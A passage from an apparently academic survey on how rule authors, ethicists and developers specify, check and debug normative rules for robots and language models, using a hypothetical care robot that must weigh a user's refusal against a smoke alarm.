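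- A situational conflict arises only in some circumstances. The robot has broken no rule so far, but everything it could do next will break one. R2 and R3 conflict in this way if a smoke alarm sounds soon after a fall and a refusal.
- A rule is redundant if removing it would allow nothing new. A second smoke rule with a deadline of five minutes would add nothing to R2. It does no harm until somebody relaxes R2 to ten minutes and finds that the robot still has to call within five.
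- Rules are over-restrictive if they exclude something the robot is supposed to do. The original R3 is an example, because it stops the robot from calling for an unconscious user.
- Rules are insufficient if they allow something their authors want to prevent. If the user refuses help and then stays on the floor for an hour, R1 to R3 never require a call.

A checker can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. To check for over-restrictiveness, it also needs a list of purposes, meaning things the robot must be able to do. To check for insufficiency, it needs a list of concerns, meaning things that must not happen. Authors write both in a variant of the rule language. The concern about the user on the floor would be:

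```
exists HumanOnFloor and (not humanAssents)
while not CallEmergencySupport within 60 minutes
```

If nobody writes this line, the checker won't report the gap.

### Two ways to check the rules

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods. One translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation for timed processes, and compares them in pairs. The model checker FDR explores every state the two rules can reach together. A conflict shows up as a deadlock, a point at which not even time can pass without breaking a rule. The method also finds pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

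Some faults involve more than two rules. In an example by Feng and colleagues, a dressing robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is undressed. A second rule, with the same exception, requires it to give a signal when it receives the request, and a third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone, so comparing the rules in pairs would miss the redundancy.

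The other method translates the whole set into a form of first-order logic. A satisfiability checker then searches for a trace that fits several statements at once. Four of the five faults become searches of this kind:

| Fault | The checker searches for a trace that | There is a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | obeys every rule and triggers the suspect rule | it finds none |
| Redundancy | obeys all the other rules and breaks the suspect rule | it finds none |
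| Over-restrictiveness | obeys every rule and achieves the purpose | it finds none |
| Insufficiency | obeys every rule and includes the concern | it finds one |

A situational conflict is harder to find, because the checker has to show that every possible continuation fails. LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool by Feng and colleagues, looks for a moment when a rule applies but other rules forbid its response for the whole time allowed. It doesn't look for what they call transitive conflicts, in which no rule yet blocks the response, so situational conflicts may remain even when the tool reports none.

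The checker can also contain mistakes. *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (2025) describes an attempt to run the same checks with another solver, cvc5. The attempt exposed "a few soundness bugs" in the translation of SLEEC into logic, and both the translation and cvc5 needed several rounds of fixes. Running the rules through a second solver seems worth the effort for a robot that decides whether to call an ambulance.

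### The fall and the smoke alarm on a timeline

In the incident, the smoke alarm requires a call between 10:01:30 and 10:03:30. That period lies entirely inside R3's ban, which lasts until 10:04:00.

Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the ban to one minute. The table shows the effect, starting from the four minutes in the published rule, and also includes the three minutes given in their discussion of the conflict.

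| Length of ban | Ban ends | Call due by | When the robot can call and obey both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10:04:00 | 10:03:30 | Never |
| 3 minutes | 10:03:00 | 10:03:30 | After 10:03:00, until 10:03:30 |
| 1 minute | 10:01:00 | 10:03:30 | From 10:01:30 to 10:03:30 |

With a three-minute ban, the robot could obey both rules only by waiting a minute and a half after the smoke alarm. Its actual call at 10:02:00 would still break R3. With a one-minute ban, that call would obey both rules.

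When the alarm follows the fall, the rules clash if the ban lasts at least two minutes longer than the gap between the two events. The four-minute ban therefore clashes with any alarm in the first two minutes after a fall. Calinescu and colleagues give this window as three minutes, but an alarm two and a half minutes after the fall would leave the robot thirty seconds to call after the ban ended. A ban shorter than two minutes never clashes with a later alarm.

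It can still clash with an earlier one. Suppose the alarm sounds at 09:58:45 and the robot has not yet called when the user falls at 10:00:00 and refuses help. R2 requires a call by 10:00:45, but the one-minute ban lasts until 10:01:00. Adding an exception for smoke to R3 would solve this. ALMI needs both changes, because the exception alone would not have helped in the original incident. The checker evaluates a rule's conditions when the rule is triggered, and there was no smoke at 10:00:00.

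Calinescu and colleagues describe a safeguard that gives a smoke alarm priority over a refusal while the robot is operating. Their revised rules don't include this priority, so an ethicist who approved the rules would not know about it.

Shortening the ban also disadvantages the user, because after any fall, with or without smoke, the robot now has to respect her refusal for one minute instead of four. The ethicist and the user should decide whether that is acceptable.

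### From a trace to a readable diagnosis

When the pairwise method finds a conflict, it produces a counterexample, which is a trace that leads to the deadlock. With one tock for every thirty seconds, the counterexample for R2 and R3 would look roughly like this:

```
<HumanOnFloor, humanAssents.false, tock, tock, tock,
 SmokeDetectorAlarm, tock, tock, tock, tock>
```

An engineer can count three tocks to the alarm and four more to R2's deadline. The trace doesn't name the rules or the forbidden call, so a lawyer would have to work out why it ends there.

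LEGOS-SLEEC gives the situation and the rules together. For the same conflict, its diagnosis would look roughly like this:

```
Situational conflict under situation:
  at 0 seconds:   HumanOnFloor, humanAssents = false
  at 90 seconds:  SmokeDetectorAlarm
For rule:
  R2 when SmokeDetectorAlarm
     then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
Because of rule:
  R3 when HumanOnFloor then [duty to call]
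     unless (not humanAssents)
     then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The tool also highlights the clauses that cause the conflict. The checker proves that nobody can obey all the rules in this situation, and the tool traces that proof back to the events, conditions and time limits it used, so the highlighting is faithful to what the checker did. In R3, it would highlight the fall, the refusal and the ban, but not the duty to call, which isn't part of the contradiction.

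The first version listed the value of every measure at every moment. ALMI's full rule set has 15 measures, and people working on one of its conflicts needed three. The new version by Kolyakov and colleagues shows only the measures that appear in the triggers or defeaters of the conflicting rules. For a gap, it shows an example of the unwanted behaviour and lists the rules that mention the same events.

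*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which gives a large language model the counterexample, the rules, their formal translation and a description of the system. The model fills in a template with the names of the two rules, a scenario, the type of error, a justification and two possible repairs. For ALMI, the scenario might read: "The user falls and refuses a call. Ninety seconds later the smoke alarm sounds. R2 requires a call by 10:03:30, but R3 forbids one until 10:04:00."

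This is the easiest of the three versions to read, but there is no proof that the language model interpreted the trace correctly. A good interface would show the sentences first and the highlighted rules directly below, so that the author can compare the two.

Rule authors may also want to know why each rule exists. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* gives an example in which a patient's new consent settings take effect while a system is still tracking her vital signs outdoors. Continuing would violate her consent, but stopping would defeat the purpose of monitoring her. LEGOS-SLEEC reports the clashing rules, and the team can trace each one to the goal and values they recorded for it earlier.

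### Tests with rule authors

Feng and colleagues tried their checker on nine systems, including ALMI. Eight specialists, including lawyers, ethicists and engineers, worked in small teams to write 233 rules, which they reviewed by hand before running the checker. All eight were co-authors of the paper, but they did not help build the checker.

The checks took less than a minute per system. They found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 gaps that the teams considered relevant. They found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had removed them during the review. These figures total 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues give 40 for what appears to be the same exercise. The exact number is uncertain, but by any count the tool found dozens of faults in rules that people had already reviewed together.

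ALMI's 39 rules had three situational conflicts and one relevant gap. Its team added four rules and deleted one. Across all nine systems, 60% of rule changes added a rule and 23% refined one. Each new rule can conflict with the old ones, so a team should run the checker again after every repair.

The teams dismissed six reported gaps as spurious because they had described the concern too broadly. They said they would have preferred to skip the manual review, which would have saved at least ten hours, and asked for suggested repairs. Feng and colleagues had no comparison group, so the study can't show how many of the faults people would have found without the tool.

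Kolyakov and colleagues then compared the old and new diagnoses in a test with four people. Each person used each version to resolve one situational conflict and one gap, always on a different system. The table gives their times, presumably in minutes.

| Participant | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Gap, old version | Gap, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
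| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |
| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |

Everyone was faster with the new version. On average, the time fell by about 43% for conflicts and 52% for gaps. But the psychologist and the doctor used the old version on ALMI's conflict and the new one on a conflict in a driver-monitoring system, while the engineer and the philosopher did the reverse. The doctor resolved ALMI's conflict faster with the old version than either of them did with the new one. With four people, differences between individuals and between cases are about as large as the effect of the tool. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about which pair began with the old version, so a reader can't tell how much practice helped. Kolyakov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the time saved came from the new editor's auto-completion.

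The list of related rules helped when it was short. For a health-monitoring system, the tool suggested three rules, and participants used one or two of them. For a forest-protection drone, it suggested nine, and reading those was little better than reading the whole set.

Kleijwegt and colleagues tested SLEEC-LLM with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, but they don't report the size of each group. They planted four errors in each of two rule sets, one for ALMI and one for the drone, and gave each group 25 minutes per set. Each group used the language model on its first set and worked without it on the second.

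With the language model, both groups fixed all four errors, the ALMI group in 12.5 minutes and the drone group in the full 25. Without it, both groups fixed two of four before time ran out. Practice should have helped them in the second task, which they did without the model, so the order may have made the model's benefit look smaller, although tiredness would have had the opposite effect. Participants said the suggestions made them more confident, but they had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

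Kleijwegt and colleagues measured how long the groups took and how often they resubmitted the rules, but not whether the repaired rules were good. One of the repairs in the model's template is to remove a rule, and deleting R3 would end its conflict with R2 whether or not the remaining rules were good. A better test would be to ask experts who had not seen the suggestions whether they would approve the repaired rules.

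### What language models add and miss

Language models may be more useful for writing and repairing rules than for finding faults. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, measured these tasks separately in their own rule language, FrameX. In five runs, a model drafted a rule from a policy sentence, and every final rule passed six test cases the model hadn't seen. Three runs succeeded at the first attempt, and the other two each needed one repair, for the same syntax error.

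The wording of error messages strongly affected whether the model could repair a faulty draft. When the checker returned "expected ';'", the model succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. When the message specified the fix, the model succeeded in all 10 runs from the same drafts. Across a larger set of policies, such messages raised successful repairs from 8 to 14 out of 15. They might also help human authors with syntax, though Handschuh and colleagues tested only language models.

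In a separate comparison, static checks, which analyse the rules without running them, found every structural fault the researchers had planted. Language models were much less reliable on the same kind of material. With 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule (one that can never take effect) in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases. ALMI has 39 rules, so asking a chatbot whether they are consistent would be a poor substitute for running the checker.

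A sensible division of work is to have the model propose a repair, the checker test it and a person decide whether to adopt it. Handschuh and colleagues use this arrangement and stop the model after a fixed number of attempts or when it gets the same error message twice. They admit that a draft can pass every test case and still be wrong in a situation none of them covers.

### When the authors disagree

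A rule set can pass every check and still be wrong. If ALMI's only rule about falls forbade it to make any call in the first hour after a fall, the set would be consistent. The checker would flag the rule only if somebody had written down a purpose or a concern that the rule defeats.

A conflict doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The people who wrote R2 and R3 may not have considered smoke after a fall. Or the ethicist may believe that a competent adult can refuse rescue even from a fire, while the lawyer believes that the danger to neighbours overrides her refusal. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) quotes the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people who oppose each other over a decision have not made an error of logic. They are arguing about which rule applies and what it is for.

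The checker's diagnosis looks the same in both cases, so the interface needs another way to distinguish them. It could show each author the situation without the rules and ask what the robot should do. If they all say it should call, the wording is at fault and someone can fix it. If their answers differ, the authors themselves disagree, and a developer should not settle that by adjusting a time limit. Feng and colleagues' teams had a similar discussion when the tool reported that patients could disconnect their health-monitoring sensors, and the teams had to decide whether that was bad.

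*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes an advisor that weighs the norms of stakeholders who disagree. It keeps a separate set of norms for each stakeholder and builds arguments from them. In the paper's example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana. Its options are to do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The parents' norms support telling only them, the manufacturer's norms oppose reporting customers unless the law requires it, and the legal norms require calling the police.

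An argument can attack another by reaching the opposite conclusion, as the parents' and the law's arguments do. It can also deny one of the other argument's assumptions, or deny that a norm applies in this case. The teenager argues that smoking for medical reasons does not count as illegal, which would remove the basis for the law's argument. An observation that the smoking is recreational defeats the teenager's argument.

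The advisor then looks for the largest sets of arguments that do not attack one another and can counter every attack from outside. It finds two, one containing the law's argument and the other containing the parents' and the manufacturer's. It chooses between them by comparing the values they serve, using a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Under one method of comparison, a set is chosen if, for every value in the other set, it has one ranked at least as high. Legality ranks highest, so the advisor chooses the set with the law's argument, and the home calls the police.

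Liao and colleagues also consider a second method, which requires only that everything in one set rank at least as high as the lowest value in the other. Both sets include health, so they tie. The outcome therefore depends on the ranking and the method of comparison, and the argument between the stakeholders determines neither. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given and leave open how to decide it fairly. They expect certification authorities to provide it, but would let users set it for systems that can't do serious harm.

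In ALMI's case, the user's refusal is a reason not to call, based on her autonomy, and the smoke alarm is a reason to call, based on safety. Ranking the two values would resolve the conflict, but the rule authors may not need to. Someone could argue that the user refused help with a fall, not a fire, so her refusal doesn't cover this call. If everyone accepts that, the conflict disappears whichever value ranks higher. An advisor that had only a ranking of safety above autonomy would miss this argument.

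The advisor can justify its choice by naming the argument behind the action and showing, for each objection, which accepted argument defeats it. Liao and colleagues suggest also showing the defeated arguments, because people usually want to know why the system did one thing rather than another.

Liao and colleagues illustrate the advisor with this one example and have not tested it with real stakeholders. Alcaraz, who builds on it, notes that it often works poorly in large environments where the effects of an action are uncertain and every option breaks some norm. People also often have to write the norms by hand, and the reasons for exceptions are even harder to collect.

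ALMI's team could avoid some of these problems by using such an advisor before release, on the situations the checker has found. Conflicts that nobody foresaw would still go to the operator while the robot is running. Each rule author should see all the arguments and confirm that the ones attributed to her are hers. The user, or someone who knows her well, should check the arguments made on her behalf. The interface should collect everyone's norms before sharing any of them, because whoever writes last may gain an unfair advantage, as Liao and colleagues point out.

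The care provider should approve the ranking and the comparison method along with the rules, because changing either can reverse a decision even if the rules stay the same. Liao and colleagues assume that each stakeholder's values stay the same for the life of the system. But a user's cognitive impairment may worsen and her wishes may change, so the provider should also agree on a date to go through the ranking with her again.

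## Setting behaviour through example cases, preferences and plain-language policies

An ethicist may be certain that a care robot should call for help after one fall and not after another, yet be unable to write the rule that separates the two. Instead of using a formal rule language such as SLEEC, she can judge example cases and let a program work out the rule. The robot's user can choose from prepared settings. If the system contains a large language model, experts can write a policy for it in ordinary prose. These methods are easier than writing SLEEC rules, but they make it harder to predict what the system will do.

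### Deriving a principle from judged cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe a program that derives an ethical principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. They think ethicists often agree on what to do in a particular case, even if the principle behind their agreement is hard to state.

For each case, an ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy. She gives each action a whole-number score on each feature and enters which action is better. GenEth infers a duty to maximise a feature if the better action has more of it, and to minimise it if the better action has less. The program then subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's to get a positive case, which the principle must accept. The reverse subtraction gives a negative case, which the principle must reject.

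GenEth finds the principle by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that fits every positive example and no negative one. The rule has the form below, where Δ is the amount by which action A fulfils a duty better than action B:

```
Prefer A to B if
     (Δduty1 ≥ bound and Δduty2 ≥ bound and ...)
  or (Δduty1 ≥ bound and Δduty2 ≥ bound and ...)
  or ...
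```

The bounds start at their lowest possible values, so the rule accepts everything. GenEth raises them until the rule accepts no negative case. If this also excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause to cover it. Anderson and Anderson had earlier proved that a fixed weight for each duty can't capture how duties interact.

In an invented example for ALMI, the user has fallen and refused help, and the robot can either call for help anyway or respect her refusal.

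| Case | Extra harm avoided by calling | Effect of calling on autonomy | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She is hurt | 2 | −1 | Call |
| 2. She is only bruised | 1 | −1 | Don't call |

Case 1 gives the positive case (2, −1). Case 2 gives (−1, 1), with the signs reversed because respecting her refusal is the better action. GenEth's procedure could arrive at this rule:

```
Prefer A to B if
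      Δharm avoided ≥ 2
  or (Δharm avoided ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ 0)
```

The robot therefore overrides a refusal if respecting it would lead to at least 2 more units of harm than overriding it, and respects the refusal if the difference is at most 1. This threshold follows from the ethicists' two verdicts, although they never stated it.

In case 3, the user is hurt exactly as in case 1, so the scores are again 2 and −1. But months ago, when she was thinking clearly, she agreed with her carers that the robot should not call about an injury like this one. The ethicists say it shouldn't call. No threshold can fit both this verdict and the opposite one in case 1, because the scores are the same.

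GenEth detects contradictions of this kind. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the scores don't yet record. The ethicists can add a feature, such as keeping an agreement, or widen the scale of an existing one. Suppose they decide that breaking the agreement costs 2 units of autonomy rather than 1. The rule could then become:

```
Prefer A to B if
     (Δharm avoided ≥ 2 and Δautonomy ≥ -1)
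  or (Δharm avoided ≥ -1 and Δautonomy ≥ 0)
  or  Δautonomy ≥ 2
```

The rule now fits all three verdicts, but its last clause sets no limit on harm because none of the cases required one. If the house were on fire and a call would avoid 4 more units of harm but still reduce autonomy by 2 units, the robot would not call under this rule, though it would have called under the rule from the first two cases. A fourth case about a fire would fix this, but someone would have to think of including it.

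Anderson and Anderson's own example has a similar weakness. They entered six cases about when a car should take control from its driver. Under one clause of the resulting principle, an action is preferable if it keeps the car better in its lane. Under another, it is preferable if it better prevents imminent harm to people. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, the lane clause supports taking control, but the harm clause supports leaving it with her. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover every situation such a car would meet, and expect more cases to refine the principle.

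The interface partly helps with this. It shows each clause in a plain-language tab and draws a graph that links every case to its features, its duties and the clause it satisfies. A help function suggests what type of case might refine the principle. It would also be useful to see which outcomes in a set of familiar situations had changed after each new case, because the ethicists who entered case 3 would then have noticed the fire.

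Every clause comes from particular cases, so the robot can cite those cases to justify an action. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how GenEth compares two options feature by feature and then refers to the principle. This justification doesn't explain where the scores came from. Somebody has to decide that a suspected broken wrist counts as 2 units of harm, and the robot has to estimate that number while the user is on the floor. Anderson and Anderson leave the estimate to other components of the system.

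Other systems learn from cases in the same way. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes EthEl, which reminds elderly patients to take their medication. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) applies the method to customer service, where companies' codes of ethics are too abstract to settle individual cases. The system starts with the parts of a company's code that give a clear decision and learns the missing detail from interactions with customers.

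### The ethical Turing test

Anderson and Anderson evaluated GenEth's principles with what they call an ethical Turing test, which the machine passes if enough of its answers to a set of dilemmas match an ethicist's. They gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on each dilemma.

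This result is less impressive than it looks, partly because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 dilemmas. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. About 60% of the dilemmas were cases from which GenEth had derived its principles. On those, the answers mainly show whether other ethicists share the verdicts the project fed in. Only the remaining dilemmas test whether the principles extend to new situations.

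The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, where a health worker must try again to change the patient's mind or accept her decision. Anderson and Anderson expect few autonomous systems to work in such a sensitive area. But ALMI faces a similar question whenever its user refuses a call, so the overall figure of 88% probably overstates how much ethicists would agree with a principle for ALMI.

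Agreement on verdicts is also weak evidence of shared reasons. A robot that called after every fall would match the ethicists whenever they would call. Charisi and colleagues add that this test is open to all the objections to Turing's original test, which also relied on imitation.

Ethicists may be the wrong standard anyway. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, point out that experts are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental moral questions, and that some researchers doubt their expertise altogether. Majority opinion and the law are also flawed standards, because majorities have approved of slavery and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions, such as whether a machine may lie.

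Anderson and Anderson answer that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. However, as Tolmeijer and colleagues say, not acting is also a moral choice. If ALMI's designers forbade it to decide about refusals, it would still either call or not call, and the designers would have made that decision for it.

### Presets, previews and defaults

Ethicists can't know what a particular user wants, and few systems let her specify it. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 systems with some form of built-in ethics. Only about one in five had a user interface, and fewer than 17% let users give feedback. Almost all were designed on the assumption that the user could not influence the outcome.

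A preset is a package of settings that a user can choose without understanding the rules behind it. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a robot should help its user think about which values matter most to her, for example by explaining "what would happen" in different situations under each choice. She can then consider a concrete question about a fall instead of an abstract one about autonomy.

ALMI's repaired fall rule leaves open what the robot should do once the one-minute ban on calling is over, and presets could reasonably fill this gap. A preview might look like this:

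| What would happen if | "Call soon" | "Ask me again" | "Ring my carer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| You fall, say no, and are still on the floor a minute later | The robot calls the emergency services | The robot asks you again every few minutes | The robot rings your carer |
| You fall and don't answer | The robot calls the emergency services | The same | The same |
| You fall, say no, and then the smoke alarm sounds | The robot calls the emergency services | The same | The same |

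The last two rows matter as much as the first, because they show the user what she can't change. If the preview left them out, she might believe that "Ask me again" would keep the emergency services away during a fire.

A preview can become false when somebody changes the rules, so the interface should generate it from the rules the robot is actually running. Charisi and colleagues propose robots that also simulate the results of their actions before acting. The user could ask "What would you do?" and watch the simulation on a laptop or tablet. Charisi and colleagues describe this as an idea and report no user tests. Even an accurate simulation would typically assume that the robot hears the user correctly, so the preview should include a case in which it doesn't.

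Many people will keep the default. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, cites a study in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate. In another study, 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was preselected, compared with 50% when it wasn't. Columbia Business School describes an analysis of 58 such studies with 73,675 participants, in which defaults had a considerable effect, shifting decisions by 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations on average. White adds that more recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. None of these figures comes from care robots, so we can't use them to predict how many of ALMI's users would keep a preset.

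The donation study also had a group with no default, whose members had to choose, and 79% of them chose to donate. That is close to the 82% who donated when that was the default, so the default of not donating seems to have kept many willing people from donating. Asking every ALMI user to choose would avoid this problem. The robot still needs a setting for users who can't or won't choose, and the interface should record that nobody chose it. Otherwise, an investigator might later mistake the provider's default for the user's wish.

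*Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a paper on robots in senior living communities, cites earlier work in which people caring for someone at home also wanted to set up and control the robot themselves. It describes an approach in which the robot asks the caregiver whenever residents request something outside their prescribed care. This keeps the robot in a supporting role and probably works well when a resident asks for a second dessert. It would work poorly for a refusal after a fall, because the carer may take longer to answer than the user can safely wait, and the answer may overrule the user, whose autonomy the setting was supposed to protect. If the carer chooses the preset, the screen should show this, and the user should see the same preview.

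### Writing policies for a language model

Presets suit robots that respond in a limited number of ways. A system that talks freely can respond in too many ways to list, so developers of large language models write policies, which are sets of rules, guidelines and aims in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are published examples.

*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two companies use these documents. The Model Spec guides the researchers who train OpenAI's models and the testers who try to make them misbehave, and the models also learn from it directly. Anthropic has an AI system judge answers against the constitution's principles and uses its feedback to train Claude. Developers write most such policies themselves. They regularly ask outside experts to test models before release, but Feng, Kuo and colleagues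 found little documentation of experts helping to write the policies.

Between January and April 2024, nine clinical mental health experts took part in 19 online workshops that OpenAI organised with outside researchers. In these sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they sorted examples of what users might ask a chatbot, then proposed, merged and voted on rules in a shared spreadsheet. The experts enjoyed working together, and realistic conversations helped them find problems that needed a rule. But they spent a lot of time on wording, and they had no model that followed their draft rules. One of them worried that a rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

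Feng, Kuo and colleagues then built PolicyPad with the same experts. The centre of the screen is a shared document in which everyone writes the policy. Each person also has a private sidebar with sample conversations, called scenarios, and a language model that follows the current draft. The group works in a loop:

- Someone opens a scenario, reads the model's answer and flags anything that seems wrong.
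- The group drafts a statement to correct it. Text in a special block stays visible to the group, but the model ignores it until they agree on it.
- Each person generates new answers under the revised policy, or continues the conversation to look for weak points.
- The group saves a version. PolicyPad then produces a new answer for every scenario, gives the version a title that describes the main changes, and checks the policy against the group's criteria for a good policy. Users can compare the answers with those from earlier versions.

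The group can also draft a policy by starting from the response they want. They open a scenario for everyone and rewrite the model's response together. A second language model then suggests a policy statement that would lead to a similar response.

The evaluation involved 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Five of the experts had taken part in the earlier workshops. Each group had 25 minutes to write one section of a policy in PolicyPad and 25 minutes to write another in a simpler tool. One section covered the model's tone and the other its firm limits. The simpler tool had the same editor and model, but no built-in scenarios or criteria. The researchers varied the order of the tools and tasks.

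| Measure | PolicyPad | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Statements judged new compared with existing policies | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all statements written with the tool | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Other groups' rating for important considerations, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Other groups' agreement with the policy, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The new statements were often specific. One group of lawyers wanted the model to answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Another wanted it to ask where the user lives before giving a full answer, because the law varies by location. Mental health experts wanted it to say early on that the conversation isn't confidential, and to keep its answers short in a crisis.

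New statements are not necessarily better, and the other groups rated the two sets of policies about the same. The judgement of novelty is also somewhat unreliable. A language model filtered the statements, and two members of the research team then made the final decisions. Their agreement before discussion was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The comparison included Anthropic's 2023 constitution, so a later version may already contain some of the "new" ideas.

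It is also unclear which part of PolicyPad made the difference. Participants using the simpler tool received only the opening messages of the scenarios, in a separate document and on request, so full scenarios alone might have produced most of the gain. But these participants also found ways to look at the same answer together, such as sharing a screen or pasting model answers into the document, which suggests that doing so was useful.

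Participants accepted every statement that PolicyPad suggested. Some participants said the suggestions put their thoughts into words, and one accepted imperfect suggestions because they led to other ideas. People in these groups also rarely contradicted one another. A polite group with 25 minutes may agree too easily to ready-made text from an interface. The interface could ask each person to approve or reject a suggestion privately before the group sees the result.

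The groups did disagree on larger questions. Several lawyers argued that lawyers' professional rules don't apply to AI, and one pointed out that a model bound by them couldn't even begin to suggest an answer. Several groups wrote limits to stop the model from imitating a professional. Feng, Kuo and colleagues see this as a way for experts to influence how AI affects their work, including whether it replaces them. The experts therefore have a personal stake in when the model refers people to a professional. The sessions didn't include the people who would be referred, who might not be able to afford a lawyer or a therapist.

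Feng, Kuo and colleagues describe related tools for other people who set rules. ConstitutionMaker turns one user's written criticism of an answer into a principle for her own chatbot. Policy Projector helps AI safety staff write if-then rules for moderating content. PolicyCraft lets a group discuss cases and vote on a policy.

### What a policy author needs to see

If a governor enforces a rule against calling and has the right information, the robot doesn't call, whatever its planning component proposes. A written policy has no such check. PolicyPad adds the policy to the model's instructions, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also use their policies in training. In both cases, the policy changes how likely the model is to give each answer. The model may misinterpret a vague statement, and conflicting statements can train it towards different answers.

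One legal group added a criterion that no two statements in its policy should conflict. PolicyPad uses a language model to check such criteria, but unlike the formal checks available for SLEEC rules, this can't prove that a policy has no conflicts. A policy's author therefore has to judge it largely by what the model does.

Suppose ALMI used a language model to talk to its user, and an ethicist added the sentence "Don't press the user to accept help." Her interface could run each test case ten times before and after the change. The numbers here are invented:

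| Test case | Desired response | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| She falls and clearly refuses help | Accept the refusal without arguing | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| She falls and mumbles something | Ask again whether she is hurt | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| It is time for lunch and she says "later" | Offer to remind her again | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The first row shows that the sentence does what the ethicist wanted. The other two show side effects that she would miss if she tested only the case she had in mind. She could then rewrite the sentence so that it applies only to a clear refusal and rerun all the cases.

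Repeated runs matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When a group saves a new version of its policy, PolicyPad produces only one new answer per scenario, so a different answer may be due to chance rather than the policy edit. Its sessions also began with only five scenarios, which is too few to reveal many side effects. A larger set should include ordinary situations that seem unrelated to the edit, and people other than the policy's author should write some of them.

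The comparison should show the changed text and the changed answers side by side, and this applies to published policies too. A reader who compares two versions of the Model Spec can see which sentences OpenAI changed, but she can't tell from the text alone how the models' behaviour changed.

Test results also don't carry over from one model to another. PolicyPad's experts tried their policies as instructions to Meta's Llama 3.3, which Feng, Kuo and colleagues chose partly because it had no detailed policy trained into it. If a developer trained the same policy into a different model, the answers might well differ, so the experts would need to see their test cases run again on the model that people will use.

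Nine good answers out of ten may be too few for some requirements. The ethicist can accept that ALMI sometimes sounds a little pushy about lunch. But if the robot must call the emergency services after every smoke alarm, the governor should enforce this as a rule, and the policy should cover only how the robot tells the user that it is calling.

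## What developers need to inspect

If ALMI's fall detector misses a fall, the fall rule never applies, however well it is written. The formal checks on the rules can't detect this failure, because they take the value of every measure as given. To find out why the robot did something wrong, a developer has to trace the action through the whole system, from the sensors to the telephone line.

### Working backwards from a wrong action

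Suppose nobody repaired the fault that made ALMI discard its user's refusal. A week after the incident she falls again, this time without any smoke. She says no, but the robot calls the emergency services thirty seconds after the fall, which even the shortened one-minute ban forbids.

An action like this passes through four stages. In perception, a detector or recogniser processes images or sound. Software then converts its output into a measure that the rules can use, such as humanAssents. The rules determine what the robot must do, and the robot does it in the execution stage. The table gives an invented record of the second fall, starting with the last stage.

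| Stage | What the developer sees | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Call command after 30 seconds, line open after 32 | The robot really did call |
| Rule | R3 applied with humanAssents = true and required a call | Correct for that value |
| Measure | Recogniser's confidence 0.55, minimum 0.60; value when below the minimum: true | The fault is here |
| Perception | Transcript: "no", confidence 0.55 | The recogniser heard what the user says she said |

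The recogniser identified the user's answer correctly, but the software discarded it because the confidence score was slightly below the minimum, and then treated her as having agreed. The developer could lower the minimum or have the robot ask again after an unclear answer. Either change affects how much a refusal counts, so the developer should raise it with the rule authors first.

At the execution stage, the developer's view should include evidence that an action took effect, because a success message can be wrong. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a program-repair agent that never applied its fix to the code, although the tool responsible had returned a success message. ALMI's call function could similarly report success as soon as it passes the number to the phone module, even if the line is dead. For a call, the evidence could be the phone network's own record of the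 connection.

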